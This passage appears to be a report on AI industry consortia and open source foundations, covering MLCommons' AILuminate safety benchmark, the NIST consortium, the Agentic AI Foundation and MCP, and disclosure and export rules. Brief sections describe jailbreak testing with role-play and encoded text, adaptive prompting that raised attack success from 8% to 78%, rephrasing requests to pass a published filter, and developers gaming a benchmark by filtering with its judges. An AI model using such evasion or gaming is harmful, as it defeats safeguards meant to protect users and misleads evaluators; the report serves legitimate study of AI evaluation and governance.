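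In return, the group accepts its parent's procedures and priorities. Approval can be slow even for small matters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells applicants to its AI consortium that a member must amend its research agreement to add or remove a participating employee. The parent may also have other business that competes for money and attention. MLCommons, for example, started out measuring computer speed. Many members will also have little at stake in frontier safety. A law firm or a hardware maker may reasonably want guidance on buying software more than a test of whether an unreleased model can deceive its developers.

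### MLCommons and the AILuminate benchmark

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a community formed in 2018 to compare how fast computers run machine learning. It has been a 501(c)(6) trade association since 2020, and its board balances academia, small companies and large companies. Individuals can also join, and they made up 13 of the 18 new members in the 2026 filing, including one in Beijing.

MLCommons' safety group released a trial benchmark, version 0.5, in 2024. While building it, the developers found a series of flaws that could give users a false sense of safety, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on its successor, AILuminate 1.0, launched in December 2024. InsideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) lists contributors from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, from civil society,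 and from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a test of ordinary chatbots in which the user asks for something harmful and the model gives one reply. It covers 12 categories of hazard:

- The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
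- The non-physical hazards are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- Sexual content and specialised advice count as contextual hazards, because they are harmful in some products and acceptable in others. Organisations that apply the standard can leave them out.

A full test uses 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category. Some are written as if from a naive user who asks outright for harmful material. Others are written as if from someone who knows a little about safeguards and adds a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. None simulates an expert attacker who keeps adapting to the model's replies.

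MLCommons bought the prompts from three suppliers. It had more than 25 candidates and invited six to submit full proposals. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and a seventh managed the process without scoring. The 12,000 official prompts are confidential, but MLCommons also has a practice set of the same size. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set under an open licence, and developers can request the rest.

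The group's secrets are therefore the official test prompts, which belong to the parent consortium and reveal nothing about a member's technology. When MLCommons tests a model through its developer's API, however, the developer's computers receive those prompts. The paper lists this among the ways the benchmark could fail.

Several AI models judge the replies together, which reduces the risk that one developer's model will favour models from its own family. MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their judgments, because a developer could use the same judges to filter its product's replies and get a perfect score. People check a small sample. The group tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many harmless replies.

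The score *S* is the percentage of replies that violate the standard. MLCommons divides *S* by a reference system's score to get the ratio *S*\*. The reference score is the worse of the scores of the two best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column below shows what each grade would require if the reference score were 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies |
|---|---|---|
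| Excellent | *S* ≤ 0.1% | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | *S*\* ≤ 0.5 | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 < *S*\* < 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 ≤ *S*\* < 3 | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | *S*\* ≥ 3 | 6% or more |

A model graded Excellent can give at most 12 violating replies in the whole test. Every other grade is relative to a reference, so a model graded Good is about as safe as the best small open models, but not necessarily safe. A model that never changes can also lose its grade as the reference improves, which makes grades from different years hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak scale has the same problem.

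MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives version 1.0 grades for 15 systems from 2024. None was Excellent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 MoE were Very Good. Eight were Good, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B were both Fair by themselves and Good with a filter on their output. OLMo, an older open model included as a control, was Poor. These differences need caution because Ghosh and colleagues warn that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade.

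### Later versions

*MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (insideHPC, 2025) reported that version 1.1 of AILuminate added French in February 2025. That May, MLCommons (2025) published trial scores for Chinese-language models. It had produced the scores with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and it announced a similar partnership with the Indian trade association Nasscom.

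The group has since addressed one of the largest omissions in version 1.0. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that tests a model with plain harmful requests, then again with standard jailbreaks such as role-playing and encoded text. The difference between the two results is the "resilience gap". MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for the trial version, shows that 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades. No system did better than Good. The grade boundaries imply that the reference system gave violating replies about 15% of the time, so a model could earn a Good even if more than 20% of its replies were violating.

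MLCommons removed the names of all 39 systems, which is defensible for a trial version whose errors could unfairly damage a company. But the results show buyers that jailbreaks work on most products without identifying which ones to avoid, and a developer with a bad score faces no public pressure to improve.

By May 2026 the AILuminate family had 59,624 test prompts and 477 images, and MLCommons had tested 109 models. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* gives these totals and lists the organisations whose people have worked in the group. The list includes all six members of the Frontier Model Forum but not xAI, and it does not show how much each organisation contributed. The version 1.0 paper has co-authors from Google and Meta, but none who gives Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI as an employer, although the acknowledgements thank one person at OpenAI.

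Sponsors pay for much of the work. Companies that sponsored version 1.0 could choose to have their models among the first results, which gave them publicity. MLCommons also included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in their products, so these four could not avoid a grade by declining to pay.

MLCommons also has penalties, which the Frontier Model Forum's published rules lack. Developers may not tune a model to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, or advertise a grade for a system whose safety features have changed since the test. MLCommons can restrict a violator's use of its trademarks, publish a correction or permanently ban the system. These penalties protect the benchmark from cheating, but a developer can still sell a model graded Poor.

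In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme with support from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers could run private practice tests and official tests before releasing a model, and buyers would see a simple risk label. If the service works as planned, MLCommons will hold commercially sensitive results for unreleased products and will need to keep some of its work confidential from the competitors in its own working group.

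### The NIST consortium

NIST, the US government's measurement agency, announced a consortium around the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the work began in January 2024. The government later renamed the institute CAISI, and on 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. More than 280 organisations had joined at the start, and NIST (2026) counted over 290 in a March presentation that listed the consortium among CAISI's partnerships.

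The consortium is a set of contracts, with no separate company. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. This type of contract lets a federal laboratory work with outsiders. By law the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities to its partner, but not money. It may also keep commercially valuable results of the joint research confidential for up to five years. Members contribute mainly in kind, by providing expertise, products, data or models.

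Any organisation with something to contribute can send a letter of interest, which NIST expects to review about twice a year. NIST accepts qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, FedScoop reported. Members include state and local governments, non-profits and large technology companies. MeriTalk lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and the government's February 2024 membership list also included Amazon, Anthropic and Meta.

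NIST decides what the consortium works on, and the consortium's purpose changed along with its name. Some earlier work continues, but the focus is now on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of US-made AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. A company that joined in 2024 to work on safety could sign or leave, but it could not vote to keep the old agenda. The same could happen in any group whose parent organization answers to someone else, in this case an elected government.

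NIST describes six task groups for the new consortium:

- One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards on testing AI systems, which NIST will hand to private standards bodies to finish.
- Another develops tools for assessing the risks of AI, for use in ARIA, NIST's own evaluation programme.
- A group on measurement methods looks for gaps in the science of evaluation.
- BENGAL, run with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack.
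- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- A group on chemical and biological security, restarted from the earlier consortium, exchanges approaches to measuring those risks.

NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that little had been happening before then. After more than two years, the consortium has no finished product comparable to AILuminate. The zero drafts may change that, but even if the group writes them quickly, a second organisation will have to put them through its own procedures before they become standards.

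The government uses a broad consortium for public methods and one-to-one agreements with developers for dangerous material, even though the same agency runs both. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, including some of unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. None of this requires the consent or knowledge of the consortium's other 290 members. The agreements also gave the government access to models from xAI, which belongs to neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the MLCommons group.

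### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body. OASIS already maintained STIX, a widely used format for exchanging information about cyber threats, so it had experience working with both security specialists and competing vendors. The Coalition's founding sponsors included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with IBM, Nvidia and PayPal, but not Meta.

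The Coalition has no separate legal identity and uses OASIS's contracts and licences. Sponsors pay fees and sit on a governing board, which controls the budget and overall direction. A technical steering committee supervises the workstreams. Non-sponsors can contribute to the technical work if they accept the licence terms.

It started with three workstreams, on securing the software supply chain, preparing defenders for AI-related attacks and managing security risks. It later added one on AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages. The work is mainly about how an organisation can protect the AI it uses from theft and attack. It largely leaves out whether a model is itself too dangerous to release, which makes agreement easier among companies that disagree about that.

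The Coalition mainly publishes voluntary guidance, for instance on verifying that nobody has tampered with a model file and on responding to security incidents. In 2025 Google gave it material from the Secure AI Framework, which Google had developed, including a map of risks and the controls that address them. Competitors have more reason to build on such material once Google no longer decides every change. OASIS runs the project largely in public, so the project is unsuitable for live warnings about flaws that others could exploit.

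### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. OpenAI joined the following year. The Partnership is a 501(c)(3) charity funded by companies and philanthropic foundations, and its founders promised non-corporate members as many board seats as corporate ones. Its partners include universities, news organisations and campaign groups as well as developers. Recent additions announced by the Partnership include the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, which is itself a consortium.

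Partnership on AI's staff organise its work through consultations, steering committees and working groups. Since 2025 a policy committee and a working group have guided a project on assurance, which means checking whether an AI system meets the claims people make about it. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* is presented as a roadmap for policymakers and companies. In 2023 the organisation published guidance on releasing large AI models safely and a framework for the responsible use of synthetic media.

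The Partnership has no confidential exchange like the Frontier Model Forum's, and its members are so different that they would probably never agree on who could receive a working jailbreak. It can show a developer's plans to people who represent those the plans may harm, but the developer decides whether to change anything. The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership influence its member companies or lead them to consult civil society systematically.

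### Whether broad membership makes the work too general

Critics can argue that a large consortium open to almost anyone will publish only what no member objects to. The Partnership on AI and the Coalition for Secure AI fit this description fairly well, since they mainly produce guidance that a company can endorse without changing a model. The NIST consortium has so far produced less than either. None of the four hosts has a channel for a developer to tell other developers that its unreleased model has acquired a dangerous ability.

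MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark is harder to dismiss because version 1.0 graded named products, some of them unflatteringly. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members and far more expertise per member, yet it has not published comparable grades for their models. MLCommons succeeded with an open group partly because it gave the group a narrow task, paid suppliers for the tedious work and kept control of the official questions. A vague charter is probably a bigger cause of overly general output than a large membership.

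The objection is stronger for severe risks. AILuminate's weapons category checks whether a chatbot refuses a request or answers it. It does not assess whether the answer would help a competent person build the weapon, a judgment that requires specialists and sometimes classified information. For medical and legal advice, the judges check for a disclaimer but not for accuracy. Fixed prompts also don't show how a chatbot responds to attackers who adapt. In an exploratory study for the same project, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. An open group can commission such a study, but publishing the successful prompts would help attackers.

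Defenders of broad membership reply that it brings legitimacy and adoption, which a small group of developers lacks. Academics and civil society can object to a weak definition before it becomes the industry's measure of safety. The AILuminate group included such people, as well as an author from the European Commission's AI Office. But it held no public comment period, and its standard follows US cultural norms. Its legitimacy comes from including experts with different employers, and the wider public had little say in its definitions.

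The evidence on adoption is promising but incomplete. The partners in Singapore and India help the benchmark reach markets where a US trade association would otherwise have little standing, and KPMG can introduce it to companies that buy AI. MLCommons has tested 109 models, but that count doesn't measure how many purchases the results have influenced. If adoption is real, developers will publish an official grade when they release a model, and large buyers will turn down models with poor grades.

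## Open source foundations

MLCommons lets volunteers help design its safety test but keeps the official questions secret. Open source foundations withhold much less. Contributors to their projects usually work in public, and anyone may copy, change and sell the result, including people who never paid a fee and companies that compete with the founders.

### Who owns the name, the money and the code

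An open source foundation splits control of a project among several groups. The foundation owns the trademark and the bank account, and usually the web domain and the online repository that holds the code. A governing board, made up mostly of representatives of paying members, sets the budget. A technical committee of contributors decides which changes go into the code. A public licence lets users use the code without asking any of these groups for permission.

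The Apache License 2.0, a common choice, lets anyone use, modify and sell the material if they keep the legal notices. Contributors also license any patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe, and a user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses that patent licence. A company can therefore build a product on a competitor's contribution with little fear that the competitor will later demand payment.

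The Redis database shows why ownership of the name matters as well. In March 2024 the company behind Redis replaced its open source licence with more restrictive terms. Within days, developers from Amazon, Google and other companies copied the last open version and continued developing it at the Linux Foundation. The old licence allowed them to copy the code, but the company owned the name Redis, so they had to use a new name and chose Valkey.

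The Linux Foundation is the best-known host of this kind. Its projects include the Linux operating system and PyTorch, which many developers use to train AI models. It often groups related projects under a directed fund, which has its own budget, board, members and brand but is not a separate corporation. Under the charter of FINOS (2024), the foundation's fund for the finance industry, the governing board manages the fund and each technical project has its own charter. LF Edge (2021), a fund for computing outside large data centres, has Premier, General and Associate members, who must all be corporate members of the Linux Foundation too.

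The seL4 Foundation maintains a small operating system core designed for high security. The project's steering committee started with the people who could already approve code changes, plus three technical leaders. The committee decides who else may approve changes, and the project's technical charter calls for public discussions and decisions.

This division makes cooperation less risky for rivals. If an OpenAI engineer improves software that Anthropic started, Anthropic can't later withdraw the software, and OpenAI doesn't gain a veto over it. A sponsor that wants a change has to persuade the technical committee. If it fails, it can maintain a modified version for its own use. The board could refuse to fund a project's audits or events, but many contributors draw a salary from their employers and would carry on.

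### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a directed fund for software used by AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it on 9 December 2025, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Each founder donated a project. Block gave goose, an open source agent, and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for a software project's instructions to coding agents.

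Anthropic's donation, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is the most widely used of the three and a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. A tool's owner runs a server that lists what the tool can do. An application connects to the server, passes the list to its model and forwards the model's requests. Without a common protocol, connecting ten applications to 1,000 tools could take 10,000 connectors, one for each pair. MCP reduces that to about 1,010 pieces of software, one for each application and each tool. The donation announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits.

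The foundation has grown quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members on 22 October 2026. Its membership levels, as the Agentic AI Foundation lists them, come with very different amounts of influence:

| Level | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, for at most eight companies | A seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
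| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | No seat listed |
| Associate | Free to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No seat and no vote |

Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. The Platinum level is full, and its eight members pay a total of $2.8 million at list prices. The foundation's announcements in February, August and October 2026 named 28 new Gold members, which would pay a total of $5.6 million at list prices. The Platinum companies' hold on the board therefore comes at least as much from joining first as from what they contribute.

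At the level of the whole foundation, money and technical decisions are linked. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member. Nalley chairs the governing board and works for Amazon Web Services. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, and the board approves them. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings, which helps, but its members still have to assess projects from their own employers. When the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four new projects in October, one came from Anthropic and another from OpenAI. OpenAI's project, Open Responses, is a common format for requests to AI models. It builds on OpenAI's existing interface, so competitors will have to adapt more than OpenAI if the industry adopts it.

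The Technical Committee does not control the code of individual projects, though. Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, individuals hold the technical roles, and no company has a reserved seat. According to the protocol's design notes, this should prevent any one organisation from capturing the project. Contributors can become maintainers of one area, then core maintainers, who steer the whole specification. Two lead maintainers appoint and remove the core maintainers and can veto any decision.

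Anthropic has given up ownership of MCP, but its employees still have the final say on the specification because both lead maintainers work there. David Soria Parra helped create the protocol, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Den Delimarsky joined him as lead maintainer in April 2026, four months after the donation. The core maintainers include people from Amazon and OpenAI, but they cannot overrule the leads.

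This is less alarming than it sounds. Delimarsky had co-written the protocol's authorisation rules and led a major release, so he had a strong claim to the job regardless of his employer. The lead maintainers are supposed to explain their reasoning in public, and they cannot change the governance rules without approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally houses MCP. Anyone who objects may copy the specification and develop it under another name. But persuading thousands of tool owners to switch would be hard, so this threat probably deters only serious abuse.

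The Open Secure AI Alliance raises a similar worry. Nvidia started the coalition to develop open technologies for AI security, and it moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2026. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, liked the idea of such a group but was uneasy about how much one party directed it. Moving to a foundation immediately changes who owns the name and the accounts, but any change in who does most of the work depends on whether other companies assign engineers to the alliance.

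Rivals work together at the AAIF. In January 2026 MCP gained an extension called MCP Apps, which lets a tool show forms, charts and other interactive displays inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it jointly, starting from OpenAI's kit and a community project, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. Nalley credits the AAIF's neutral governance for the collaboration, but the release came seven weeks after the donation, so some of the work had probably started earlier. Both companies also gained a product feature, so MCP Apps is weak evidence that they would cooperate on a safeguard that cost them sales.

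### Security work at the AAIF

The AAIF's safety-related work mostly concerns agent security. One problem is authorisation in MCP. An application that asks to act on a user's account at another service normally does so through a system called OAuth, and its developer registers it with that service beforehand. But MCP applications and servers often connect with no prior contact. Nalley explains that an attacker can exploit this by tricking a user into granting access.

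The maintainers have proposed several remedies. An application could publish a document that lets servers check its identity. Registries could list trusted software, and conformance tests could show whether a product follows the rules. Delimarsky also added resource indicators to the specification. These name the service an access token is valid for, so that other services can reject the token if someone steals it.

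The foundation's seven working groups, including one on security and privacy and another on identity and trust, draft proposals for the board and the Technical Committee. Members at every level can take part, though Nalley reports that Platinum and Gold members chair the groups. OpenSandbox, a project that Alibaba contributed in October, lets agents run code in an isolated environment. This can limit the damage from a faulty or hostile agent, but it does not help a developer decide whether the model behind the agent is too dangerous to release.

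### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation is closer to that question because it aims to help assessors check AI systems. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 17 June 2026 with 13 members. They included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, the chip designer Arm, and five makers of industrial or telecoms equipment: Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson. The other three were Armilla AI, Nemko and the compliance company Naaia. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta, three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, were not among them.

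International standards tend to be general. A standard may require a company to test its system for bias, for example, without specifying what evidence an assessor should accept. Appia plans to fill such gaps with two layers of public specifications, one containing requirements and guidance and the other helping assessors check whether a system meets them. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, expects a common framework to lower costs and build trust.

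Appia's specifications will be modular, so that each company provides evidence only for the part it is responsible for and passes that evidence on to its customers. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* uses a recruitment tool to show why this is needed. One company develops the language model, another adapts it to judge candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's personnel system and the employer configures it. If a rejected candidate asks how the tool reached its decision, no single company can answer. Under Appia's scheme, the model's developer would supply evidence about the model once, and the others would reuse it.

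Reusing evidence saves work but can mislead. A model may pass its tests and then behave differently after the second company has adapted it, because further training can weaken safeguards. The evidence becomes less reliable the more the version in use differs from the version tested, so Appia's modules will need rules on which changes require a new test.

*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives OpenAI's reasons for helping to found Appia. OpenAI sees third-party checks against standards as a "critical missing trust layer", and hopes a shared technical language will let institutions in different countries rely on one another's work. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global affairs, suggested Appia could turn emerging practices for frontier models into open specifications. OpenAI does not propose to share secrets through Appia. In the same statement, it calls for "trusted channels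 for sharing risk findings", but as part of cooperation between governments.

It is uncertain how much Appia will do about severe risks. Craig Shank, its executive director, introduced it with examples from loans, schools and jobs, and many of its members make industrial equipment. These members mainly need to show customers and regulators that an AI product meets existing rules, and would have little use for a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Google and OpenAI are also planning SAFA with Anthropic, and may prefer to write criteria for frontier models there.

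Clubic objects that Appia's members will write rules they have to follow. Several are companies that the European Union's AI Act is meant to regulate. Members such as Nemko, which tests and certifies products, and Armilla AI, which insures AI systems, stand to gain from demand for assessments. The EU retains an important check, because meeting an Appia specification does not by itself create a legal presumption that a product complies with the Act. That presumption requires a European standard that the European Commission has accepted for the purpose. Appia also plans an advisory council with members from universities, governments and civil society, but organizations can usually overrule or ignore their advisers.

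Appia published a white paper at launch and started a group on the AI Act. The launch announcement gave no date for a first specification. Once it has finished one, Appia may be able to move quickly, because it belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that specialises in specifications. The Joint Development Foundation can submit finished specifications to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. OpenChain, a specification for managing open source licences, became an international standard this way in 2020.

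### OpenSSF and ROOST

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation set up in 2020, works on the security of open source software. Its Scorecard tool checks projects for risky practices, such as accepting changes that nobody has reviewed. Its Sigstore project lets developers sign their software so that users can detect tampering. In 2025 OpenSSF released a tool for signing AI models in the same way. A signature lets users check that a model file has not changed since the developer signed it, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves.

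ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox were among its founding partners. It provides free software for finding and reviewing harmful content, which small platforms often cannot afford to build. ROOST worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that sort content according to a policy the user writes.

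Some of the material for this work has to stay closed. Platforms find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with lists of digital fingerprints. The matching software can be public, while authorised organisations control the lists. AI developers could likewise publish the software that tests a model's biological weapons capabilities and let authorised organisations control the test questions.

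### What suits open development

Evaluation software fits an open source foundation well. Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute released as open source in 2024, runs tests on models and records the results. Outsiders can examine the program for mistakes and add new kinds of test. A developer can also run it on secret test questions without sharing them.

Agent protocols suit open source foundations for a different reason. They are useful only if competitors adopt the same one, which developers cannot do unless the specification is open to them.

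Reporting formats also benefit from open development, even when the reports are confidential. One example is TRACE, a format for recording what an AI agent did and under which rules. The security company OPAQUE gave it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026, after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), each record links the agent's software, the policies in force, the type of data and the tools it used. The computer's hardware authenticates the record, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the operator's word. The Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work, which shows that one project can have two hosts.

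A similar format could make model evaluations easier to compare. OpenAI wants testers to disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. An open project could turn this list into a standard form. Developers could then publish some completed forms and send others only to a government.

Unpatched flaws and hazardous biological test items are unsuitable for open source release. The answer key to a question about making a pathogen more dangerous may include some of the instructions for doing so. Once someone uploads it to a public repository, other people can copy it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. A licence cannot solve this problem. The widely accepted Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to exclude particular people or fields of use, so one that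 prohibited weapons research would not be open source. The people most likely to misuse the material would probably ignore such a term anyway.

Publishing a safety filter lets outsiders find the harmless content it wrongly blocks and the languages it handles badly, but it also lets attackers run the filter on their own computers and rephrase a request until it passes. For a similar reason, MLCommons hides the models that judge responses in its benchmark. A sensible compromise is to publish the general tool and let each company keep its own settings and latest rules private.

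### Private security lists and delayed disclosure

Open projects keep some secrets, but only for a short time. They usually do this through delayed disclosure, in which a few people fix a flaw in private before telling everyone else. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to a private mailing list instead of the public bug tracker. The project's security team confirms the flaw and writes a fix. It may also warn selected companies that distribute the software, provided they accept an embargo, which requires them to stay silent until an agreed date. On that date the project releases the fix and a public notice, and users install the update.

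Each project sets its own rules for handling security problems. At KernelCI (2026), a Linux Foundation project that tests new versions of the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, the technical steering committee's duties include setting the policy for reporting them. The kernel's own developers have long kept embargoes short. Their policy has allowed them to withhold a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The short limit puts pressure on everyone to act and leaves less time for a leak to do harm.

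Meltdown, a flaw in Intel and some other processors, showed how hard it is for an open project to keep a secret. Researchers reported it in mid-2017, and the companies planned to announce it on 9 January 2018. Linux developers had to prepare their fix in public code. Outsiders noticed the developers rushing through an unusually large change and worked out roughly what it was for. Press reports then forced the companies to disclose the flaw on 3 January, six days early.

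AI developers could use delayed disclosure for ordinary bugs in shared software, such as an error in MCP that lets an attacker steal data. It is less suitable for flaws in models. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, so publishing it may never become safe. A developer that has released a model for download cannot make users install a safer version. Hazardous biological knowledge remains dangerous after 14 days or a year. For such information, developers need a host that can keep secrets indefinitely, as the Frontier Model Forum tries to do.

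### Chinese developers, export rules and sanctions

Chinese companies, which the Frontier Model Forum has so far left out, are prominent in the AAIF. Huawei and Lenovo were among the new Gold members in February 2026. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, joined at the same level in August, when the foundation was also preparing a conference in China (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Ant Group followed in October. NIST became an Associate member the same month, so the foundation now includes both a US government agency and Huawei.

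US law allows this partly because the work is public. Export controls generally do not cover software and technical information that anyone can obtain without restriction, although extra conditions apply to some encryption software. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so suppliers need a licence to send it items subject to the controls. A Huawei engineer does not need a licence to read a public specification and suggest changes to it, but an American company might need one to send the same engineer unpublished technical details. The US Commerce Department has exempted some exchanges that help develop standards, but the exemption has conditions, and lawyers have to check each case.

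Sanctions are stricter because they can prohibit services and other dealings with a person or company, even when the information involved is public. In October 2024 Linux developers removed about a dozen people with apparent Russian ties from the kernel's list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. Those people could still download the code and change their own copies, because a public licence protects the right to use the work. It does not guarantee a say in the project, and they lost their official role.

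Chinese law creates another difficulty for private security lists. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. Other members of a private list would have to assume that a Chinese participant might face similar pressure to report flaws to the ministry.

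An exchange between American and Chinese developers that covered only vulnerabilities would have to stay private until the flaws were fixed. Export rules restrict private exchanges the most, and Chinese reporting rules make them hard to keep secret.

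## Alliances whose members are other alliances

American and Chinese developers could cooperate without joining the same organisation if their alliances dealt with each other. Alliances that wanted to do this regularly could set up an umbrella body with alliances as its members. Each alliance would keep its own membership rules, fees and confidentiality terms.

### How an umbrella body works

An umbrella body can be small, with a few staff and a council of delegates from the member alliances. Much of its work is liaison. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, lets outside organisations send representatives to its technical committees, who receive drafts and can comment on them but can't vote. This lets both sides learn each other's plans early without giving up independence.

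An umbrella alliance can also map where its members' work overlaps. Such mapping often produces a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another. In 2023 NIST and a Singaporean government agency published one between NIST's framework for managing AI risks and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A company that has gathered evidence for one framework can look up where the same evidence would serve for the other.

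Mutual recognition requires more of the members, because each accepts another's tests or standards as equal to its own. National bodies that accredit testing laboratories have had such an arrangement since 2000. They inspect one another's work and treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so exporters do not need a new test in every country. This would be harder for AI evaluators, because with margins of error as wide as AILuminate's, two competent laboratories could grade the same model differently without either making a mistake.

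Members can also issue joint texts, such as definitions or guidance on testing. Delegates normally need their own alliances to approve a draft, and those alliances may have to consult their member companies.

An umbrella alliance can bind the alliances that join it, but it has no contract with their member companies, and an alliance cannot delegate a power it lacks. MLCommons controls its own grades, so it could promise to accept another body's test results, but it could not promise that Google would fix a model that failed. The Frontier Model Forum's members do not have to share anything even with one another, so the Forum could hardly promise outsiders a steady supply of warnings.

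An umbrella body could require each alliance to write joint decisions into its membership contract, which would then bind the companies. But a company that disliked a decision could leave its alliance, and in an alliance that developers govern themselves, they would first have to approve the contract clause. Umbrella bodies are therefore best suited to things that alliances control, such as test methods, formats and vocabulary.

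### Proposals for frontier AI

No alliance of alliances appears to exist for frontier AI safety, and nobody seems to have proposed one under that name. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) come closest to proposing one in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They argue that "separate governance efforts need to become closely connected joint action", with shared mechanisms for evaluating models, verifying commitments and reporting incidents. In their review of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. They found another clear gap in the exchange of risk information across borders.

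Their plan gives roles to governments, companies, research institutions and international organisations, so it is broader and looser than an umbrella organisation for existing alliances. The report's contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the Cloud Security Alliance, but nobody from the Frontier Model Forum's six members, without whom a plan to link separate efforts will achieve little.

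### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI models, data and software. Several of its more than 50 founding members and collaborators were umbrella or membership bodies, including the Linux Foundation, MLCommons, the Partnership on AI and the Mass Open Cloud Alliance, which Boston University and Harvard operate. Most of the others were companies and universities that joined directly, so the AI Alliance is a consortium with some alliances among its members.

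The AI Alliance had the delegation problem from the start. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all joined the Partnership on AI years earlier, but none of them was a founding member of the Alliance. The Partnership's decision to join the Alliance did not commit these companies to anything, least of all to releasing their best models openly.

In June 2025 the AI Alliance incorporated as two non-profits, a 501(c)(3) charity for research and education and a 501(c)(6) trade association for advocacy and industry standards. AI Alliance (2025) announced that Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta would co-chair both boards, and that a steering committee drawn from 20 member organisations would continue to guide the projects. By August 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page showed Annunziata as sole chairman of the charity and the only listed director of the association. The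 page listed nobody from Meta on either board, although Meta still appeared among the members.

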